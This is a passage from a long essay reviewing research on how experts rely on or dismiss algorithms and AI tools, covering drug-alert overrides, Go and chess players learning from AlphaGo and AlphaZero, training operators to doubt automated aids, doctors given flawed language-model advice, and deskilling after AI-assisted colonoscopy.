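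Before choosing between the model and the human, participants in four of the studies saw the results of the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither. The model was more accurate in all four. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the business students and nearly twice as much for the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

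Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Even these people tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four comparisons the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the human's errors did not put people off the human in the same way.

Part of the lost confidence was reasonable. In one airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. Anyone who expected that much should lower their expectations after seeing the results. The mistake was then choosing a human who was even less accurate. After seeing the model perform, participants were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human.

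The finding does not mean that people generally dislike algorithms. Dietvorst's paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm make mistakes, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers have cited it as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. In their own experiments, members of the public estimated a quantity from an image and predicted how popular songs would be and who would be attracted to whom. Participants followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

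However, this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that people who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. Doctors who consult a language model are in both situations, because they are experts comparing its answer with their own. The professional forecasters may have stuck to a familiar way of forecasting, or they may have overrated their own skill.

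### The habit of dismissing drug alerts

A doctor who prescribes electronically may see a warning that a drug interacts with another, that the patient has a recorded allergy, or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, often with a click and a brief reason. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a literature review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of such alerts.

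Many alerts are not useful, so a high override rate does not show that clinicians are careless. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* that clinicians overrode slightly more than half of the alerts they received. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate.

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate, a little under 80 per cent, but the reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. For example, a doctor may know that a patient's recorded "allergy" was really an upset stomach and that the drug is safe. A doctor who overrides a kidney alert may not have looked at the latest blood test, and weak kidneys can let a drug build up to a harmful level.

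Clinicians would produce this pattern if they carried a habit learned on useless alerts over to useful ones, like the pharmacist in the first section. But the override rates would look the same if clinicians had read the kidney alerts and disagreed with them, perhaps because they thought the recommended doses were too cautious.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examines why clinicians ignore alerts. Primary-care clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the alerts repeated earlier ones about the same patient. However, they did not become less likely to accept a newly introduced alert over time. Clinicians may have rejected repeated alerts out of habit, but it is also sensible to ignore a warning one has already considered. The result for the new alert is evidence against the idea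 that clinicians gradually stop noticing all alerts.

Researchers could study this better by adapting the experiment by Crooks and McNeil, who varied the number of practice problems before the water-jar test. They could give some doctors 40 useless alerts and others 40 alerts, half of them useful, then show everyone the same important warning about a kidney dose. If more doctors in the first group dismissed it, the habit would have carried over. Eye-tracking could then distinguish doctors who read the warning and rejected it, probably because they had learned to distrust the system, from those who looked only at the override button out of habit.

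### Telling a mental set from justified distrust

Calibrated reliance sometimes means rejecting the answer of a tool that is better on average, because an expert may know something about the case that the tool does not. Whether a rejection was justified is also a separate question from why the doctor made it. A doctor who dismisses every alert out of habit will be right about most allergy alerts, and one who weighs a good suggestion carefully may still reject it by mistake.

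The four conditions for the Einstellung effect help identify why an expert passed over the machine's better answer. Here, the earlier solution is the expert's own answer or a habit of rejecting the tool, and the better solution is the machine's answer. The third condition then requires that comparable experts accept the machine's answer when they see it without already having the earlier solution.

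| Study | Earlier solution came first | Better answer available | Comparable people without the earlier solution accepted it | Attention recorded during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh | Not recorded | Unclear, as it depended on the doctor's prompts | Not tested | No |
| Fogliato | Yes, in one group | Often | Partly, but they accepted wrong answers too | No |
| Agarwal | Yes, for some readings | Often | Not tested | Only time and clicks |
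| Dietvorst | Yes, in some groups | Yes, on average | No sign that it mattered | No |
| Nanji | Not recorded | Often, for kidney alerts | Not tested | No |

Only the study by Dietvorst and colleagues separates the effect of already having an answer from the effect of distrust. Some participants made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and others saw the model's results without forecasting. Making forecasts first did not significantly turn people against the model, but seeing its errors did. The cause was therefore distrust, which was unjustified because the model forecast better. But the participants were choosing between two forecasters and did not have to search for an answer, so we can infer little from the result about a doctor who never thinks of the right disease.

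Agarwal and colleagues show that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but not why. The average weight of 0.26 could mean that radiologists moved part of the way towards the AI's answer in every case, as a cautious person would, or that they accepted it in some cases and ignored it in others, which would fit a mental set better. Fogliato's experiment shows that giving an answer first makes people less willing to accept the AI's, but it doesn't show whether the first answer blocks their search for a better one or they are reluctant to reverse a decision. Neither Goh's trial nor the override figures can distinguish a mental set from distrust.

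A more decisive experiment would vary both possible causes. Half the doctors would read a case with a clue that suggests a familiar but wrong diagnosis, and half would read it without the clue. Half of each group would then learn that a machine had been right in 90 of its last 100 cases, before everyone saw the machine's correct diagnosis. Removing the clue should increase acceptance more than the good record does if doctors reject the answer because of a mental set, and the good record should increase it more if they reject the answer out of distrust.

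## Go and chess players who learned from stronger programs

The doctors in Goh's trial gained little from a program that outscored them. Professional Go players, however, now play the opening better than they did before stronger programs appeared, even without a program's help.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. Either professionals didn't know enough to find such moves, or their habits kept them from considering such moves.

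### Move quality before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played in official matches between January 2014 and March 2020. They used Leela Zero, a free program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move cost the player:

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

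If the program's move leaves a player with a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 51 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 points, and for half of all moves it was less than 1.7 points.

At first, Go players could see only the moves AlphaGo made in its games. Leela Zero became public in October 2017, and similar programs and teaching tools followed. Players could then enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning for each alternative, and find out how the program would answer a different move.

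The gap barely changed in the 19 months between these events, then fell markedly. Nearly all the visible improvement came in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, the professionals were no closer to the program than before. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a similar result by Choi and colleagues, who found that decisions improved by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release and by about two points in less than two years. Choi's team dates that release to early 2017.

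Shin and other colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which also measured how often players chose moves not found in earlier recorded games. They found a clear rise in new opening variations between 2018 and 2021. Players' moves also improved over this period, and the new moves tended to be good. This suggests that players benefited from breaking with habit. But a move that is new to human games can still come straight from a program, so novelty does not show that the players invented the moves themselves.

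A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better teaching or a talented new generation. Shin and colleagues therefore looked at professionals who were doing military service when the programs appeared and could not study with the programs. These players did not improve, which is the best evidence that the programs caused the change, although soldiers presumably also had less time to practise in other ways.

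The measure also favours imitation, because a player who makes Leela Zero's preferred move gets a gap of zero. Shin and colleagues checked that it reflects good play by showing that winners had smaller gaps than losers. They also applied it to a 13-year-old professional who admitted using a program during an online match in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 point in that match and 2.4 points in her other 51 matches. A small gap therefore indicates good moves, but not whether the player understood them, memorised them or copied them from a screen.

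It is also uncertain how far the Einstellung effect held the professionals back. The familiar moves probably came to mind first, but there is no comparable group without the old habits to show that the professionals could have found the better moves unaided. The chess masters found the short mate once the smothered mate was impossible, whereas the Go players improved only after they could consult a program at length, which suggests that a lack of knowledge held them back as well as habit. In Choi's study, younger players improved much more than older ones. This fits the idea that long practice strengthens a mental set, but the younger players may also have spent more time with the software.

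### How an opening falls out of use

Professionals sometimes drop a move for reasons that have little to do with its results. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from a well-known opening. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, more and more players played the eighth move at K16, and they won a respectable share of those games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, judged the move worse than the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional play.

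Beheim reports the return of another abandoned opening, but not of K16. In this opening, Black starts on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner, and White replies on the 3-3 point of the opposite corner. It disappeared between 1992 and 2015, then reappeared after AlphaGo. Its return is weak evidence that programs lead players to revive rejected ideas, because it is still rare and Beheim doesn't explain why players had given it up. Programs could plausibly have this effect when players had abandoned a move because of a famous verdict, as with K16, since a player can now check that verdict against a program's estimate in minutes.

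### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The Go studies cannot show what any individual player learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this directly with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

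To find ideas that humans might not know, the researchers examined the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes when it evaluates a position. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. For each possible concept, they looked for a set of weights, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

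at every step, where *z* stands for the network's numbers at that point. A *v* that meets this condition marks something that AlphaZero's preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

To find out which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one concept and tested whether the program then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. The positions came from AlphaZero's own games, at points where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not capture those concepts consistently better than human games did.

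Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
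| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour exposed the black king by drawing the pawn forward. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally avoid because the queen is worth much more. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

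Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern would give at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts are separate measurements. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but all the results come from four people, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

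The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The researchers acknowledge that the lines may only have primed players to look for strange moves, but consider this less likely for grandmasters, who routinely search for unusual ideas. If priming caused the gain, the study would be better evidence of a loosened mental set, because the players would have found the new moves with knowledge they already had. If they instead learned specific concepts, their main obstacle was a lack of knowledge.

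Schut and colleagues had a way to separate these explanations, but they used it only on the program. They trained some copies of the weaker AlphaZero on positions illustrating a concept and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on the concept improved more. Researchers could run a similar experiment on grandmasters by showing half of them surprising moves unrelated to the test. If these players improved as much as the others, a general readiness to look past the natural move would explain the result.

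### Why these players could learn from a machine

A Go player who studies with a program has nothing at stake and no opponent waiting, so the player can spend an evening on one position, trying the old move, seeing how the program exploits it, and trying again. A doctor who consults a language model about a patient has to decide soon and cannot find out what the rejected treatment would have done.

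The players also had good reason to believe the program. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11. Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The X-ray program in Agarwal's experiment had no such lead over the radiologists, so many of them could reasonably expect to catch its mistakes.

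Professionals knew by 2016 that AlphaGo was stronger than they were, but this was apparently not enough, because their moves hardly improved until they could use a program to analyse their own positions. Shin and colleagues conclude that players need to see a program's reasoning as well as its actions. However, the new programs also gave players far more material to study, and a display showing a 54 per cent chance of winning for one move and 51 for another does not explain why the first is better. The improvement could have come from the quantity of feedback, the chance to explore alternatives, or both.

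Beheim notes that young chess players in particular improved after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, but that later programs, including AlphaZero, had no clear disruptive effect on chess. Access to a much stronger program may help most when players have never had one before.

### Copied moves as a new habit

Players who abandon old habits may adopt the program's habits instead. *Hybrid social learning* describes research that replayed 300 years of human Go games and found that players had increasingly chosen the same moves as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017. The paper suggests that humans copy the program's solutions and keep using them. In chess, 60 per cent of the experts surveyed for *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, though the survey measured their opinions rather than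 how people play.

Players can agree with a program without having copied it. Beheim found that Go programs trained without any human games still favoured the main families of openings that humans had developed. Much of the tradition was evidently sound, although Ke Jie said after his defeat that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go.

The loss of variety began before AI. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024. Variety had been falling since the 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012. It rose moderately after AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level. Beheim links the long decline to many small groups of players merging into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from these findings that researchers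 must separate the effect of a program from the effect of the networks through which its advice spreads.

However, two moves are too few to show whether play has become less varied. Players could vary their first moves and still copy the same 30-move sequence afterwards. A 2025 paper by Choi and colleagues, *The dual edges of AI*, linked AI to players converging on fewer patterns of play.

Copying becomes a harmful mental set only if it keeps players from finding a better move when the position changes. Saariluoma showed that this can happen in chess, where practising a new solution made players overlook another one. None of these studies tested for it by changing a position that Go players had studied with a program. Researchers could move one stone so that the program's usual move becomes second best, then compare players who had memorised the original line with equally strong players who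 had not.

Play after the opening gives some indication of how much players have merely memorised. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) counted errors that lost at least three points of territory in 200 professional games played since 2016, considering only positions where both sides still had a real chance of winning. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but made them on 5 to 10 per cent of moves 80 to 150 and on nearly 15 per cent towards move 190.

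Memorised openings would produce this pattern, but so would fatigue, time pressure and harder positions. Shin's comparison is more informative because it includes games played before the programs were available. It shows no improvement after move 50, but its data end in March 2020, and players may have learned more since.

Cerioli and colleagues also report a change that memorised openings cannot easily explain. They used another program, KataGo, to measure how much control of one area of the board depends on control of others. The program estimates who will control each area, adds a stone at a random point and estimates again. Areas whose estimates shift together have a strong link. Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, which is high when many areas depend strongly on one another.

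Go professionals since 2016 have sustained more tension than those of 2000 to 2015, including in the middle of the game, and have come closer to the level of strong programs. They may have learned to leave several fights unresolved that earlier players would have settled. But the rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so superhuman programs cannot have started it. More tension also does not necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have the most.

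## Training experts to use and to doubt a tool

The Go professionals studied with programs but had to play their matches without them. Plant operators and doctors can often use a tool while making a decision, so their training also has to teach them when to doubt it, for example by letting them see it fail.

### Meeting a failure during practice

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this kind of training in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 24 participants operated a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests what to do about it. Before accepting the diagnosis, the operator can check it by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers could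 see how thoroughly each person had checked.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compares trainees who saw an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during practice with trainees who were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) followed it. That number is too small to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking.

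*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a second experiment from 2008, in which the aid failed in a different way: it gave no alert when something broke. The researchers warned all the participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the people who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed faults during training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well (22 and 18 per cent failed to respond). The warned group had apparently learned from the first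 miss what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped only with the first missed fault, though in a real spacecraft that fault could be fatal.

At the last fault, the alarm worked but the diagnosis was wrong. This time 74 per cent of participants followed the aid, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed faults had taught people to watch for them but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues had earlier found that people who were given wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Trainees may therefore need to experience each type of failure separately, although these experiments had only about a dozen people in each group.

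### How long the caution lasts

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other half had the same session without the early failure.

| Correct diagnoses in a row before the final wrong one | Followed it after an early failure | Followed it without an early failure |
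|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |

The early failure made people much less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the aid fail also checked its correct diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify them, while the others opened 92 per cent. This difference lasted the whole session, even though the first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered.

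It is less certain that the protection against errors lasted. Almost all of the difference in the table comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, as did three who had not. There were so few errors that this pattern could be due to chance, but the experiment is weak evidence that one failure protects people for even two hours, and it provides no evidence about the following month.

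The experiment also bears on whether a mental set needs repetition. If each correct diagnosis strengthens a habit of accepting the aid's answers, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. But among students who had not seen an early failure, fewer followed it after 20 than after five. They had all practised with the aid beforehand, however, so the habit could already have formed.

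These experiments counted the wrong diagnoses that people accepted, so they give little evidence of whether the training also made people reject correct ones. It might have, because Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a good model after seeing its errors. But his participants could not check individual forecasts, while the students in the simulation could check the next diagnosis after a failure instead of rejecting it. Showing trainees a tool's mistakes is probably safer when they can also check its next answer.

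### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed to verify it, perhaps out of trust or to save effort. The other five had opened everything.

The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked what the students had seen. Of the five who had checked fully, one knew the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. The other four could not correctly report the evidence. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but the reading was much lower than normal.

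These three students may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, like the people who reported a red three of hearts when the card was black. This would be close to the broad sense of the Einstellung effect, in which one activated idea controls what a person notices. But unlike the chess players, who spent little time looking at the squares of the better solution, the students did open the decisive reading and missed what it meant.

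They may instead have clicked through the checks as a routine and guessed when the researchers questioned them. Poor memory alone is a less likely explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked. The third condition for the Einstellung effect is not met, because every student had the aid and nobody knows how many would have identified the fault without it.

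An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it did not. Training people only to open more readings would not help someone who already opens them all. A supervisor checking the computer's records would also see that such a person had opened every necessary reading, and could wrongly conclude that the check was thorough.

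Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey's own experiments are consistent with this conclusion. They show that exposure to failures can make wrongful acceptance less common, but some people still followed the aid afterwards.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

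A general course on AI might protect experts from more types of error than practice with one type of failure would. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who had completed such a course. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

All 44 doctors had received 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

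| | Unchanged recommendations | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for diagnostic reasoning (%) | 84.9 | 73.3 |
| Most likely diagnosis correct (%) | 90.5 | 76.1 |

After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20) and the share of correct diagnoses by 18 points (10 to 27). Bad advice therefore still impaired the doctors' judgement, even though they had twenty hours of training and were free to ignore it.

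The averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors who saw planted errors must have diagnosed about 62 per cent of the other three cases correctly, despite the wrong recommendations.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Without the course, the doctors might have got only 40 per cent of those cases right, or 62 per cent, or even more if the course had made them too confident in language models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial by the same team, but all 60 doctors in it had also received training.

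The trial also had no group that worked without recommendations, so it is unclear how much harm the bad advice did. Suppose doctors would get 75 per cent of these cases right by themselves, 90 per cent with good advice and 62 per cent with bad advice. The gap between good and bad advice would be 28 points, but only 13 would come from doctors being misled. The other 15 would come from losing the help of good advice. Without a group that worked unaided, the trial also does not meet the third condition for the Einstellung effect.

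We also cannot tell whether the course changed how often doctors wrongly rejected good advice. Doctors who received unchanged recommendations still gave the wrong diagnosis in about 10 per cent of cases. They may have rejected good advice in some of these cases and never read it in others. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give each group good advice, bad advice or none. Repeating the test six months later would show whether any benefit lasted.

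### Teaching doctors about their own biases

Medical schools also teach students about biases in their own thinking, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning*, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies, which are deliberate habits meant to counter particular biases, such as looking for a second abnormality after finding the first. Students who had learned these strategies did no better than other students on cases designed to provoke the biases.

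Most of the warned group in Bahner's study still missed the aid's first failure, and the warning "Don't be blind" in the water-jar experiments helped only some of the people who received it.

Knowing about a bias may not help people, because they have to recognise it in the case they are working on and may see no sign of it there. Suppose a doctor sees a man with a hot, swollen knee and thinks of gout, which he has had before. She has taken a course on bias, so she asks herself whether she has settled on gout too early and goes over the evidence. His uric acid is high, the pain came on overnight, and he had a large meal with wine the evening before. All of this fits gout, so she concludes that she isn't biased. An infected joint could look much the same, but she has not tested the fluid in his knee because she was thinking about gout.

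The doctor did what the course taught her, but her first idea also determined where she looked when she checked it. The same thing happened to the chess players who believed they were looking for a shorter mate. Telling people to consider alternatives does not help them identify the one they have missed.

More specific teaching has had better results. Mamede and colleagues (2020), in *Immunising Physicians Against Availability Bias in Diagnostic Reasoning*, had hospital residents practise telling apart diseases that look alike. A week later, the researchers exposed the residents to one diagnosis and then gave them cases that resembled it but had a different cause. Residents who had practised with that group of diseases were less likely to be misled. In the swollen knee example, this teaching would train the doctor to think of infection whenever she thinks of gout, and to know which test distinguishes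 them.

This suggests that specific medical knowledge can reduce the wrongful acceptance of a familiar diagnosis for at least a week. The experiment did not involve a machine. A doctor who can distinguish gout from infection should be better able to reject a language model's wrong suggestion of gout and to accept its correct suggestion of infection, but the result does not directly show either. The practice also covered only a few diseases, and a doctor would need much more of it to cover a whole field.

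### Teaching where a particular tool fails

Onboarding is training that introduces people to a particular tool before they use it. In *"Hello AI"*, Cai and colleagues (2019) asked pathologists what they wanted to know about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. They wanted to know its general strengths and weaknesses, and what its designers had built it to do. The pathologists compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to be overcautious can take that into account. The study did not test whether knowing these things about the assistant improved the pathologists' diagnoses.

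*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for teaching people when to rely on an AI. The method searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and people learn the resulting rules before they start work. One rule might be that a program often misses traffic lights at night but is reliable in daylight. In tests on recognising objects in images and answering questions, this training could make people and the AI more accurate together.

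Unlike exposure to failures, rules of this kind could reduce both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, because people also learn from them when to rely on the tool more. But higher overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes became less common, and neither task involved experts doing their usual work. We also don't know how long people would remember the rules, or whether they would notice when an update to the tool made a rule wrong.

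A rule about when a tool fails could itself create a mental set. Someone who has learned that a program fails at night may stop checking it during the day. Bahner's participants similarly learned to watch for missed faults but went on accepting wrong diagnoses.

Practice on varied problems might avoid this. Unlike Luchins' participants, who could solve every practice problem with one method, trainees could work through a mixture of cases in which the tool was right, was wrong, or failed to raise an alarm when it should have. They would have to look at each case because no single response would work every time. The mixture would need plenty of correct answers. Otherwise trainees might underestimate the tool, as participants did in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues when they saw a tool's weaknesses first.

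Researchers could compare the two approaches by teaching one group the tool's known weaknesses during onboarding and giving another group varied practice. Both groups would then face a known type of failure and a new one. Onboarding should work better for the known type, because people would already know what to look for. Varied practice should work better for the new type if it prevents a narrow habit from forming. Researchers could also test both groups on cases where the tool is correct, to see whether either had become too suspicious of it.

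### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

Using a tool every day is also a kind of training, and it may change how experts work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the bowel. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, so hospitals measure how often each doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark possible polyps with a box on the live video.

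In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They included only colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the 19 experienced doctors. These doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

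This matters to patients because doctors who find fewer adenomas tend to have more patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of centres without it. The patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may have been falling for another reason. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between the colonoscopies, but the adjustment could only account for differences that the researchers recorded.

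Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors for longer in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

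| | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After removing AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they seem to have kept little of this gain when they later worked without it. Their overall detection rate stayed higher than before AI, mostly because the doctors with higher detection rates performed more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the seven doctors performed only 14 to 25 each. After accounting for this, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03).

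The experienced doctors showed no clear gain or loss. The estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. It also classified polyps by size rather than by whether they were adenomas, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore disappear after doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have lost little when they stopped using AI, because it had not improved their results. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and a doctor who pays little attention to a tool is unlikely to become dependent on it.

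### Lost skill or a habit of waiting for the box

If the Polish result is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Doctors may have lost some of their skill at recognising polyps. Or they may have kept the skill but developed a mental set, such as looking at the middle of the screen and waiting for a box to draw their attention elsewhere. That habit works when the AI is on, but without the boxes the doctor may never look directly at a polyp near the edge.

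Some evidence supports the second explanation. According to Pedersen and colleagues, an experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. If they continue to search this way without AI, they will probably miss more. The Norwegian result also fits a habit that fades once the tool is gone, but doctors could also recover a lost skill through practice. The average for the whole phase could also have hidden a short drop immediately after the AI was removed.

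The Polish study doesn't establish all four conditions for the Einstellung effect. A better way of searching was available, since the doctors had used one before, but nobody recorded how they searched or what they thought they were doing. The doctors may simply have become less careful, or the patients may have changed.

Researchers could test whether doctors have lost skill or only formed a habit of not searching properly by showing them short recordings from colonoscopies without AI. In some recordings, an arrow would point to a patch of bowel, and the doctor would only have to say whether it was a polyp. In others, the doctor would have to find the polyp. Doctors who had lost skill should do worse on both types, while those who had only formed the habit should do worse just on the second. Eye-tracking could show which parts of the picture they had missed.

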